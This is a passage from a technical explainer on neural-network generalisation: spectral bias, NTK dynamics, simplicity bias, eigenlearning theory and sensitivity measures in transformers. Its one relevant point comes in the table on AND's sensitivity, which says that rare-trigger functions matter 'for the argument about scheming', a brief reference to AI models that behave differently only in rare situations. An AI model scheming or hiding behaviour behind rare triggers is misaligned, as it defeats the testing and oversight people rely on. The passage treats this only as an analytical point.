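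Jacobs and Burkholz argue that small batches can restore the usual order because their gradients are noisy. The signs of 0.1 and 0.2 are both 1, but if we first add random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average signs are about 0.08 and 0.16. Averaged over many noisy steps, Muon's update therefore becomes roughly proportional to the gradient again, and strong features grow faster. In their equations, the separation between strong and weak features is weaker than under gradient descent, but it increases with depth. They also report that smaller batches led to simpler internal representations in vision and language models, meaning that fewer patterns carried most of the variation.

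The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge isn't true of real batches. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches in both of their experiments and still found a difference, so small batches don't always restore the effect fully. How small a batch must be to restore the effect in a given network is still an open question.

Both papers concern the order in which a network learns strong and weak features. This is related to spectral bias, since slow variation is often the strongest pattern in natural data, but the two are different. The bright pixel shows the difference, because its brightness is a very smooth function of the image. If an encoding made a fast wave the strongest pattern, a network that learned strong features first would learn a high frequency first. An experiment with Muon is therefore evidence about Fourier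 frequency only if someone has checked how strength and frequency are related in the data.

### A kernel that changes during training

In networks of practical size the NTK doesn't stay constant during training, but changes in response to the labels. One can follow this through the alignment between the kernel and a target function $f$:

$$\alpha(f) = \text{average over pairs } x, x' \text{ of } f(x)\,K(x,x')\,f(x')$$

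Alignment is high when inputs that the kernel treats as similar have similar labels, and a kernel learns highly aligned targets quickly. In the earlier example of two inputs, $K = 1$ between each input and itself, and $K = 0.9$ between the two. If both labels are 1, the alignment is 0.95, and if they are 1 and −1, it is 0.05.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested how much the starting kernel reveals about ordinary networks. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 images with the sign of one eigenfunction of the network's starting NTK, and varied the eigenfunction to create tasks ranging from high alignment with the kernel to low. They then trained several networks on each task, along with the linearised version of each network, whose kernel can't change. The starting kernel ranked the tasks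 correctly by difficulty, since both kinds of model did worse as the eigenvalue fell. The ordinary networks also took longer to fit the labels and moved further from their starting parameters.

The linearised models were a poor guide to the real networks' accuracy. They did much better than the real networks on the eigenfunction tasks, but much worse on tasks where a flat boundary separates the two classes. On CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two, some real networks did much better than their linearised versions, but mostly when the training set was large.

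These gaps arise because the kernel becomes more aligned with the labels during training. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on the 500th eigenfunction of its starting kernel, the kernel's alignment with that eigenfunction grew far more than its alignment with any other. The network could then fit its training labels much faster than with a fixed kernel. This change in the kernel doesn't always help on new data. They also trained a network on the 400th eigenfunction and used the resulting kernel in a linear model. The model fitted the training labels faster than one with the starting kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower. On the two-class version of CIFAR-10, the same kind of change greatly improved test accuracy for some networks.

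The network's bias comes partly from the data. The network won't necessarily learn a function late just because its eigenvalue is small at the start, since the labels can raise that eigenvalue during training. Modular addition is an extreme case, because trained networks learn waves that the starting kernel did not favour.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured what the kernel picture leaves out as the amount of data grows. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish dogs from horses and fitted its test error with a power law, $n^{-\beta}$ for $n$ training examples:

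| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Fall in test error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.307 | 51% |
| NTK of an infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 39% |
| Starting NTK of the same network | 0.185 | 35% |

Changing the learning rate, batch size or width within the usual range did not close the gap between the network and the infinite-width kernel. With the training set fixed at 4,000 examples, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. Networks of ordinary width thus do well partly because they are far from the regime where the theory is exact.

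In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, the kernel didn't settle after a short period of feature learning, which would have let the theory apply from then on. A kernel extracted after training on $n$ examples does about as well as the network itself on the task with those examples, so the change in the kernel accounts for the network's advantage. But the extracted kernel kept improving as the training set grew to about a million examples, and with a kernel frozen after 64,000 examples, the exponent was only 0.097. The experiments cover two image tasks with small convolutional networks, and Vyas and colleagues don't claim that every dataset or architecture behaves this way.

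### How long the starting bias lasts

The starting kernel's bias may still shape early training, when the kernel has hardly changed. Vyas and colleagues' results partly support this. For about the first 140 batches, the kernel barely changed and the network behaved much like a model with its starting kernel. Then the network and the model diverged. Those 140 batches were only about half of one pass through the data, in a run of 32 passes, so a claim that rests on the starting kernel alone is safe only for that small part of the run.

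Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' ranking of tasks still held after 100 passes, which suggests a longer influence. However, they chose most of those tasks to suit the kernel, and a ranking is weaker than a prediction of what the network will have learned by a given time.

The best evidence that practical networks learn low frequencies first comes from experiments that don't rely on the kernel. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained image classifiers that were free to learn features, and these still learned low-frequency label noise before high-frequency noise. The order of learning can therefore persist while the kernel changes, though this doesn't show that the starting kernel is responsible for it. If the true labels vary slowly over natural images, a kernel that aligns with them might strengthen the preference for slowly varying functions, while labels that vary rapidly but consistently might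 weaken it.

### What to check

Before assuming that a particular network learns low frequencies first, one should check the following:

- **Direct measurements.** Has anyone added noise of known frequency to the labels of this network, or one very like it? A result of this kind counts for more than any argument from the architecture.
- **Activation and scale.** For activations other than the ReLU, how large are the values that reach them after any normalisation? Are there residual connections or gates?
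- **Loss.** Does it compare the outputs themselves, or their slopes?
- **Optimiser and batch size.** If the evidence comes from gradient descent and the network was trained with Muon, does the order still hold at the batch size used?
- **Stage of training.** Does the claim concern the first few hundred steps or the finished network? The later the stage, the less the starting kernel can support it.
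- **Labels.** Do they consistently reward some rapidly varying function? If so, feature learning may make it easier to learn than the starting kernel suggests.

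## Getting from the order of learning to test error

A network can learn low frequencies first and still do badly on new data. The order of learning helps only if the finished network varies smoothly between its training points and this smooth function is the right one. A network that fits a slow wave first may still add a fast one later, and a smooth function is wrong wherever the true one varies quickly.

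### How the finished function comes out smooth

The order of learning affects test error most directly when training stops early. In the kernel regime, a network that has learned 95% of a low-frequency pattern with eigenvalue 1 has learned only 3% of a high-frequency one with eigenvalue 0.01. If the high-frequency pattern is noise in the labels, stopping at this point keeps out nearly all of it and loses only 5% of the signal. If it is part of the true function, the network misses nearly all of it.

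When training instead runs until the network fits every example, the final function still comes out smooth in the kernel regime. Each correction on a training example $x_j$ changes the output everywhere by a multiple of $K(x,x_j)$. If the output starts at zero, the trained network therefore computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j K(x,x_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the sum of all the corrections on example $j$. Fitting $n$ examples gives $n$ equations for the $n$ numbers $a_j$, which normally have exactly one solution.

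Of all the functions that fit the data, this one has the smallest kernel norm. The square of the norm is

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the amount of eigenfunction $i$ in $f$. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.001 thus costs a thousand times as much as the same amount of a pattern with eigenvalue 1. To see why $f$ is the cheapest fit, take any other function that fits the data and subtract $f$ from it. The difference $h$ is zero at every training point. In the geometry that goes with this norm, the product of $K(\cdot,x_j)$ and $h$ is $h(x_j)$, so $f$ and $h$ are at right angles and $\|f+h\|^2 = \|f\|^2 + \|h\|^2$. Any departure from $f$ between the training points adds to the norm.

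Suppose the ten evenly spaced points that can't distinguish a wave of frequency 4 from one of frequency 14 lie on a circle, and the eigenvalues fall with frequency $k$ as exactly $1/k^2$, which is roughly right for a ReLU network. Waves of frequency 6, 16, 24 and so on also fit the ten values, some of them with the sign reversed. The smallest-norm function that fits the points combines all of these waves in proportion to their eigenvalues: 0.57 of frequency 4, 0.25 of frequency 6, 0.05 of frequency 14, and less of the others. This function is the zigzag made by joining the points with straight lines. Its test error is 25% of the target's variance if the frequency-4 wave generated the data, and 130% if the frequency-14 wave did, which is worse than a flat line at zero.

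So a kernel's bias toward low frequencies is a matter of degree, and here it leaves a sizeable error even on a low-frequency target. The example also shows that the order of learning doesn't cause the smoothness, since solving the equations for $a_j$ directly, without training, gives the same zigzag. The network learns low frequencies first and ends up smooth because both depend on the same eigenvalues. This link is weaker outside the kernel regime, where the kernel changes during training and so does the set of functions it favors.

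### Counting parameter settings

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed an explanation of generalisation that doesn't involve the order of learning. The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network then computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. If the functions with the most settings are simple, even picking at random among the settings that fit the data would usually give a simple function.

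They tested this on a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and one output of 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and so $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The function ranked $r$ by frequency had a probability of about

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}$$

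By this formula, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, whereas under a uniform choice it would appear about once in $3 \times 10^{38}$. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of this range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can cover only about ten orders.

The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly measured simplicity by listing a function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and estimating how far a standard method could compress the list. This approximates description length, which is a different kind of simplicity from low frequency. They report that a function's probability also correlates with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input, so the different kinds of simplicity overlap in this small system.

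A harder test is to weaken the bias and see whether generalisation suffers. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using ten-layer tanh networks, whose preference for simple functions weakens as the standard deviation of their random starting weights increases. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. With a standard deviation of 1, the networks typically learned functions simpler than the target. At 8, they learned more complex functions and did much worse on simple targets. Networks with either setting did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

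The networks with large weights still favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with a description of $K$ bits grows as $2^K$. If the probability of each one falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes larger starting weights as changing this probability from $2^{-K}$ to $2^{-aK}$, with $a$ below 1. If $a = 0.9$, functions of complexity 100 are together $2^8 = 256$ times as likely as functions of complexity 20, although each is individually far less likely.

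This is different from limiting what a network can express, which is how classical theory explains generalisation. Mingard and colleagues also discarded every function above a chosen complexity. As they raised the limit above the target's complexity, the error of the uniform learner grew steadily, but that of the network with small starting weights hardly changed, because it almost never learned the complex functions it could represent.

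### Does the order of learning matter, then?

Both explanations predict the result for large starting weights, since Xu and colleagues found that large weights also hide the order of learning. A better test is to compare training with random sampling, which has no order of learning. In theory, one draws random parameters until a set fits every training example, then records the function they produce. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison over many datasets and architectures in which stochastic gradient descent found each function about as often as random sampling would. They show similar agreement for their seven-input networks.

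This suggests that a network could generalise about as well without learning anything in a particular order. But the agreement is approximate, and it can't hold for every optimiser. Dragutinović and colleagues' networks, trained on the same pairings, generalised well with stochastic gradient descent but poorly with a simplified Muon, even though a count of parameter settings would be the same for both.

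Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks with so many parameters generalise at all from why one design or training method does better than another, and they address only the first question. Valle Pérez and colleagues similarly cite studies in which full-batch and stochastic gradient descent differed by at most a few percent in test performance. An engineer would consider that a large difference, but it does little to explain why both methods work.

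In very wide networks, the two explanations are nearly the same. Random parameters produce random functions whose statistics depend only on a kernel, which is the NTK's counterpart for networks in which only the last layer learns. The average of the random functions that fit the data is the smallest-norm fit for that kernel. In his thesis, Mingard argues that stochastic optimisers approximate this averaging in wide networks, and examines how the approximation fails when networks learn features.

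A plot of early training is therefore weak evidence about a network trained to zero error. If the number of parameter settings that produce each function determines the outcome, one needs to know what share of the settings that fit the data produce the function in question. The function's late appearance in training would be at most a hint about that share.

### How much of each pattern a kernel recovers

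Neither a smooth function nor a common one need be correct. For kernel regression there is a theory that predicts the test error itself. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, express it through a quantity called learnability, the expected fraction of an eigenfunction that the method recovers from $n$ training examples. For a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ it is

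$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}$$

The number $\kappa$ works as a soft threshold. The method recovers nearly all of a pattern whose eigenvalue is far above $\kappa$ and almost nothing of one whose eigenvalue is far below it. If the method fits the training data exactly, $\kappa$ takes whatever value makes the learnabilities add up to the number of examples:

$$\sum_i L_i = n$$

Simon and colleagues proved that total learnability is always $n$, whatever the kernel and the data. With twenty examples, the total is twenty, and the kernel determines only how that total is divided among patterns. Raising one eigenvalue increases the learnability of its pattern and can only reduce that of the others.

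Simon and colleagues' law resembles the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible target. That average is seldom useful for a real problem because it covers so many targets, most of them structureless. The law, by contrast, needs only one complete set of patterns. Simon and colleagues illustrated it with ten points on a circle, which have ten patterns. For each choice of kernel and training set, the ten learnabilities added up to the number of training points, exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks.

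Test error depends on the learnabilities as well. If the labels have no noise and the target contains an amount $v_i$ of pattern $i$, then

$$\text{test error} = \frac{n}{n - \sum_j L_j^2}\;\sum_i (1-L_i)^2\, v_i^2$$

The sum on the right is what the method fails to recover. The factor in front is always above 1 and accounts for the error added by mistaking one pattern for another.

Suppose a kernel has 10 strong patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak ones with eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 20 noiseless examples. The condition on $\kappa$ is

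$$\frac{10}{1+\kappa} + \frac{1000 \times 0.001}{0.001+\kappa} = 20$$

which gives $\kappa \approx 0.0913$. Each strong pattern has a learnability of 0.916 and each weak one has 0.0108. The strong patterns together take 9.2 of the 20 units, and the weak ones share the remaining 10.8 so thinly that the method learns almost nothing about any of them. The factor in front is 1.74. If the target is one of the strong patterns, the test error is $1.74 \times 0.084^2$, or 1.2% of the target's variance. If it is one of the weak patterns, the error is $1.74 \times 0.989^2$, or 170%.

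An error above 100% means that answering zero everywhere would have given a lower error. Of the 170 percentage points, about 98 come from failing to learn the target. Nearly all the rest come from strong patterns in the method's answer that the target doesn't contain. With only 20 examples, a weak pattern looks partly like a combination of strong ones, so the method uses the strong ones to fit it.

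With a kernel that had no preference, so that all 1,010 eigenvalues were equal, every target would have an error of 98%. The comparison changes with the number of examples:

| Training examples | Target is a strong pattern | Target is a weak pattern | Any pattern, with equal eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 213% | 99% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 170% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 101% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.0002% | 52% | 50% |

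The strong preference helps greatly with one kind of target and hurts with the other. With weak targets, a few examples raise the error above the 100% it starts at with none. Simon and colleagues derived that, in general, the error rises from the first example if the pattern's eigenvalue is below about half the ratio of the sum of the squared eigenvalues to the sum of the eigenvalues. Here that limit is 0.45, far above the weak pattern's eigenvalue of 0.001.

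The conservation law is a theorem, but the formula for the error relies on the assumption that the kernel's patterns behave, for this purpose, like independent random numbers from a bell curve. Simon and colleagues checked the predictions on circles, spheres, strings of bits and two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predictions agreed well with both kernel regression and trained networks 500 units wide, and in one test even with networks 20 units wide.

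### Whether the target suits the bias

Most real targets mix strong and weak patterns. In the case with 20 examples, the error on a target with 95% of its variance in strong patterns and 5% in weak ones is 9.7%, most of it from the weak patterns. The biased kernel does better than the one with equal eigenvalues as long as less than about 57% of the target's variance is in weak patterns.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, measured this match between kernel and target on real data. They ranked the patterns by eigenvalue and computed the share of the target that lies in the first $m$:

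$$C(m) = \frac{v_1^2 + \cdots + v_m^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

They call this task-model alignment. With the same kernel, inputs and relative noise, if one target has a higher $C(m)$ than another for every $m$, its error as a fraction of its variance is lower at every sample size.

They used the NTK of a two-layer network to compare two tasks, distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s and distinguishing 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar, so the kernel's preference for some patterns over others was about equally strong in both tasks. But $C(m)$ rose faster for 0s and 1s, and accuracy also rose faster as they added examples. They found a similar contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a different kernel. In both comparisons, the spectral bias was nearly the same and the difference in performance came from the target.

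These predictions use information that a learner doesn't have. To compute $C(m)$, Canatar and colleagues needed the labels of the whole dataset, including the examples they held out of training. Simon and colleagues borrow the name "omniscient risk estimator" for the formula. It can explain afterwards why a kernel did well, but it can predict success on a new task only if there are separate grounds for thinking that the target lies mostly in the strong patterns. The formula is also limited for ordinary networks, because their width is finite. In a test with 50,000 hidden units, Canatar and colleagues found that it stopped matching the results once the training set was large enough for the finite width to matter.

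Parity shows how bad a mismatch can be. For any fully connected network in the kernel regime, the eigenfunctions over strings of $d$ bits are parities of subsets of the bits, and the parity of all $d$ bits has one of the smallest eigenvalues. About half of the $2^d$ patterns have an eigenvalue at least as large. By the conservation law its learnability is therefore at most $n/2^{d-1}$, and Simon and colleagues conclude that

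$$\text{test error} \ge \left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\right)^2$$

With 31 bits, getting the error below 25% takes at least 537 million examples. With 10 bits and 200 examples, the size of Xu and colleagues' experiment, the error would be at least 37%. These bounds hold for any depth or activation function as long as the network stays in the kernel regime.

### Training time and the number of examples

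Learnability also gives a more exact account of early stopping. Kernel regression can include a ridge penalty of size $\delta$ on the kernel norm, which keeps the method from fitting the data exactly. Simon and colleagues draw on earlier proofs that this penalty has almost the same effect as stopping training early, with a larger penalty corresponding to an earlier stop. The penalty reduces the sum of the learnabilities from $n$ to $n - \delta/\kappa$.

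In the example with 20 training points, a penalty of about 14 raises $\kappa$ to 1 and leaves the strong patterns half learned, as stopping early would. This lowers the error from 170% to 114% when the target is a weak pattern, because the method fits less of it with strong patterns, but raises the error from 1.2% to 29% when the target is a strong pattern.

In the error formula, noise acts like a part of the target that lies in patterns the kernel can't learn, so the method overfits it in the same way. Canatar and colleagues found that in a simple case, where all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal, the best penalty equals the variance of the noise. Without noise, any penalty makes the error fall more slowly as the training set grows. How early to stop training therefore depends on how much of the labels is noise or patterns the kernel can't learn, and spectral bias doesn't make early stopping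 a good idea in general.

Training has two stages if the eigenvalues fall as a power law, as they often do in practice. At first, the threshold $\kappa$ depends almost entirely on how long training has lasted, and the network has learned the patterns whose eigenvalues are large enough for the time available. Training and test error are about equal, and more examples would make no difference. Later, the network fits the data closely and $\kappa$ depends on the number of examples instead. The gap between training and test error is then large, and further training does not change the result.

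This accounts for an effect that Preetum Nakkiran and others observed and named the deep bootstrap. For much of training, networks with training sets of different sizes have nearly the same test error after the same number of steps. A network's test error diverges from the others' only when the network begins to fit its own training set closely. Simon and colleagues reproduced the effect with an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and with kernel regression on MNIST, and their theory predicted when the test error curves for kernel regression would separate.

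The order of learning is thus a good guide to test error until the network has fitted its data. After that, the threshold no longer depends on training time, and test error depends on which patterns the network has enough examples to determine. The time and the number of examples needed to learn a pattern both depend on its eigenvalue, so it is easy to confuse a pattern that a network learns late with one that it needs many examples to learn.

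### Cases that spectral bias does not explain

Learning low frequencies first may not be necessary for good generalisation. Hat-shaped activation functions can remove this bias when their inputs have a suitable scale, and Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which these functions improved accuracy on image classification. This is only weak evidence, because the functions may not have removed the bias in those classifiers.

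A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to ignore information it needs. Teney and colleagues' ReLU network relied on the digit in each joined image and ignored the photograph. Both predicted the label in the training images, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it used. Test error on similar images would not have revealed the problem. A low test error shows that the bias suits the data used to measure it, but not that it suits data in which the simple clue is missing.

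Spectral bias can also fail to explain why a network overfits. In *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, Heinlein and Taraz (2026) studied networks that take the starting state of a physical system and predict its state at a later time. One part of such a network supplies basic shapes, and another part, the branch, computes how much of each shape to add. Heinlein and Taraz replaced the learned shapes with the main patterns of variation in the training solutions. Each branch output then had a known target, a function of the starting state, whose frequency they could estimate. This is function frequency, measured over the space of starting states, not the fineness of the shapes.

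On artificial data in which every shape mattered about equally, the branch learned low-frequency targets better, whether they belonged to the first shapes or the last. When the first few shapes counted much more in the loss, the network still learned their high-frequency targets more slowly, but it eventually learned them because of that extra weight.

They then studied three equations. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, training and test error both rose with the estimated frequency. The network generalised on the low-frequency targets and underfitted the high-frequency ones, as expected from spectral bias.

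The advection-diffusion equation, which describes a substance that drifts and spreads, gave a different result. The network overfitted badly, its test error was about equally large for every shape, and the estimated frequencies hardly varied. Spectral bias could still have been the cause if all the targets had a higher frequency than those of the other two equations. But Heinlein and Taraz know of no reliable way to compare frequencies between the three problems, because their starting states have different numbers of coordinates. They conclude that they can't explain the overfitting by spectral bias, though they haven't shown that it played no part. They suggest that memorising the training data was easier because the solutions of this equation combine only 20 shapes, exactly the number the network had available, but they have not yet tested this.

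## Applying the idea to language models

A language model receives text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token has a number, but the numbering is arbitrary, so token 5,000 might be "river" and token 5,001 might be a piece of computer code. As in modular addition, the frequency of a wave over these numbers would depend on the numbering and not on the task.

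The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and in principle one could measure frequency over these embeddings. But training adjusts the embeddings too, so the coordinates would change while the network learned, and most points between two embeddings correspond to no text. Researchers have therefore used substitutes for frequency that work on discrete sequences. One is sensitivity, the number of single changes to the input that alter the output. Another is the complexity of the statistics behind a model's predictions, such as how common a word is or which word usually follows it.

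### Counting the changes that matter

Sensitivity is easiest to define for functions of bits. The sensitivity of $f$ at an input $x$, written $s(f,x)$, is the number of positions at which changing the bit changes the output. The average sensitivity is the mean over all $2^n$ inputs of length $n$:

$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x s(f,x)$$

The table gives the sensitivity of three functions of ten bits at each of the 1,024 possible inputs. AND outputs 1 only when all ten bits are 1.

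| Function | Inputs with sensitivity 0 | Inputs with sensitivity 1 | Inputs with sensitivity 10 | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 1,024 | 10 |
| AND | 1,013 | 10 | 1 | 0.02 |

For AND, changing any bit of the all-ones input changes the output, so the sensitivity there is 10. Ten other inputs contain exactly one 0, and only changing that 0 affects the output. For all remaining inputs, no single change has any effect, so the average sensitivity is 20/1,024. This is by far the lowest average of the three functions, but AND's highest sensitivity equals that of parity. A function whose output is the same except in one rare situation therefore counts as very simple by average sensitivity, which matters for the argument about scheming.

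Average sensitivity is closely related to frequency. If a function's outputs are 1 and −1, its average sensitivity equals the average degree of its terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. The majority vote of three bits has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3, each with a squared coefficient of ¼, so its average sensitivity is ¾ + ¾ = 1.5. Because degree corresponds to frequency for functions of bits, Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, describe a bias towards low sensitivity as an analogue of spectral bias for sequences.

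Text requires further choices because each position can hold any of thousands of tokens. In "the film was good", replacing "good" with "great" preserves the sentiment, replacing it with "bad" reverses the sentiment, and replacing it with a random token usually produces nonsense. The measured sensitivity therefore depends on which replacements the researcher allows and which texts they average over. The graph-searching task in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) is very sensitive, because changing the one token that names the target changes the output completely.

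### Transformers compared with recurrent networks

Most of the evidence that transformers favour low sensitivity comes from bit strings. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory. They first tested untrained networks on strings of 20 bits. A function chosen at random from all possible ones would be sensitive to about half the positions. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, far lower than those of the LSTMs. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

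They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training, much as the frequencies in a network's output rise when it fits a sum of waves. After fitting every label, the transformers had a much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. A random label contains no information about the labels of other strings, so this difference comes from the networks' inductive biases and not from the data.

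The result held only partly for real text. On two collections of film reviews labelled by sentiment, sensitivity again rose during training, but the transformers did not consistently end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

The two designs also differ in which parities they can learn. Given 30,000 examples, LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the label was the parity of just four of the 40 bits, the transformers generalised well, but the LSTMs memorised the training strings and did little better than chance on new ones. The transformers still succeeded when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. With 10% wrong, they fitted the correct 90% and classified new strings perfectly, although some began to fit the errors too after very long training.

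Low sensitivity alone does not make a function easy for a transformer to find, so the two targets' average sensitivities, 40 and 4, are not enough to explain these results. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the bias towards low sensitivity is not a direct explanation, and one of their experiments supports them. Transformers did not generalise well on the parity of five bits among 100, even though that target's average sensitivity is only 5. However, there are about 75 million possible sets of five bits among 100, compared with 91,390 sets of four among 40.

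*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the bias can also make transformers less able to learn functions of bits when the errors are in the inputs instead of the labels. Errors in the inputs pair some labels with the wrong strings, and the function that best fits the resulting data may be less sensitive to changes in individual bits than the true one.

### Why sensitive functions are hard to reach

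Transformers can represent parity, and earlier researchers built one by hand that computes it. Hahn and Rofin explain why such a network is nevertheless hard to find by training. Attention, which combines information from different positions, takes a weighted average over them. If the weights are spread over $n$ positions, changing one bit moves the average by only about $1/n$, but parity requires the output to reverse.

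Layer normalisation can amplify such a small difference because it divides the values inside a layer by their spread, and dividing by a spread close to zero gives a large result. Hahn and Rofin prove that the amplification needed for parity grows with the length of the input unless the weights grow instead. This amplification makes the network sensitive to slight changes in its parameters, because they change the spread and therefore the amplification.

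They measure this fragility by moving all the parameters a tiny distance in a random direction and computing the mean squared change in the output. This quantity is called sharpness. For a sufficiently wide network with outputs of 1 and −1, they prove that on very long inputs

$$\text{sharpness} \gtrsim \frac{\mathrm{as}(f)}{n}$$

apart from a correction that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. However small the move, the bound holds once the inputs are long enough. For parity the right-hand side is 1, which is the error of a network that outputs 0 for every string and so has lost all information about the answer. The average sensitivity of a majority vote grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so for majority the bound falls to zero.

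Trained networks behaved as the theory predicts. On strings of 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of transformers trained on parity rose steadily with length. Sharpness was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly rose with length, in transformers trained to compute the majority, copy the first bit or average the bits. In networks learning the parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped exactly when the training error fell to zero.

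Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs to a random ten-bit function. The networks filled in the remaining outputs, producing functions less sensitive than the true one, and sensitivity was lower when they had fewer examples. New networks trained on all 1,024 outputs reached sharper solutions when fitting the true function than when fitting the filled-in version. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Vasudeva and colleagues found beyond bit strings that lower sensitivity goes with greater robustness and flatter solutions, though a correlation doesn't show which of these causes the others.

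The theorem describes the solutions available to training, not how training reaches them, so it explains a bias in what networks learn only to the extent that training tends to find flat solutions. It also covers encoders, where every position can use the whole input, whereas most language models are decoders, where each position can use only what came before it. Hahn and Rofin say the result has no direct implications for real-world generalisation, where a preference for low sensitivity may or may not help.

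Parity becomes easy if the network can write down the running products of the bits as intermediate results. Each new product depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so its sensitivity is at most 2 however long the string is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, its sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits. A language model that writes out its reasoning can likewise compute a very sensitive function through steps that each have low sensitivity. The sensitivity of the final answer is therefore not enough to show that such a model won't learn a behaviour, because the steps it can write down matter too.

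### Changing many inputs at once

Sensitivity changes one position at a time. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose changing all of them slightly instead. For bits, suppose $y$ is a copy of $x$ in which each bit has a chance of $(1-\rho)/2$ of being flipped. With outputs of 1 and −1, the noise stability of $f$ is the average product of the outputs before and after:

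$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \text{average of } f(x)\,f(y) = \sum_S \rho^{|S|}\,c_S^2$$

Here $c_S$ is the coefficient of the product of the bits in the set $S$, and $|S|$ is its degree. Noise multiplies the contribution of a degree-$k$ term by $\rho^k$, so a stable function can't have much weight in high-degree terms. With $\rho = 0.9$, each bit has a 5% chance of flipping, and the stability is 0.90 for copying a bit, 0.35 for the parity of ten bits and 0.998 for their AND.

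Noise stability can be extended to real numbers, such as the values in embeddings, by replacing the bit flips with Gaussian noise. This makes it easier to apply to language models than a count of flipped bits. But it is still an average, so the one input at which AND is extremely sensitive barely affects it either.

Haris and colleagues also rewarded transformers for stability during training. This cut the time to generalise on addition modulo 113 from about 4,500 steps to 3,300, and they report a similar speed-up on parities of two or three bits with some of the labels wrong. On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, the model reached high accuracy on held-out text in about 75% fewer steps.

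The speed-up on modular addition doesn't show that transformers are naturally biased toward stable functions. Changing either number always changes the correct answer, so the target is as sensitive to its two numbers as a function can be. The result on text without the reward is more relevant to the order of learning. Models became less stable as training continued, which fits a progression from insensitive functions to more sensitive ones.

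### Inputs at which no single change matters

An average can also conceal whether a function has any completely insensitive inputs. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, therefore studied the number of inputs at each level of sensitivity, as in the table of ten-bit functions. They proved that a transformer with $L$ layers, width $D$ and random parameters almost surely has at least

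$$N^{(D-1)/(2L)\,-\,5}$$

inputs of sensitivity zero among the strings of length $N$, once $N$ is large enough. A function picked evenly from all functions of $N$ bits has only one such input on average, and about a 37% chance of having none. The result therefore reflects a bias in transformers, and not just a larger supply of insensitive functions.

Neither copying the first bit nor parity has any inputs of sensitivity zero. By this theorem, random parameters almost never produce either function on long strings, and Kövér and colleagues call such functions "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs. Yet when they trained transformers to copy the first bit of 100-bit strings, every one learned to do it perfectly.

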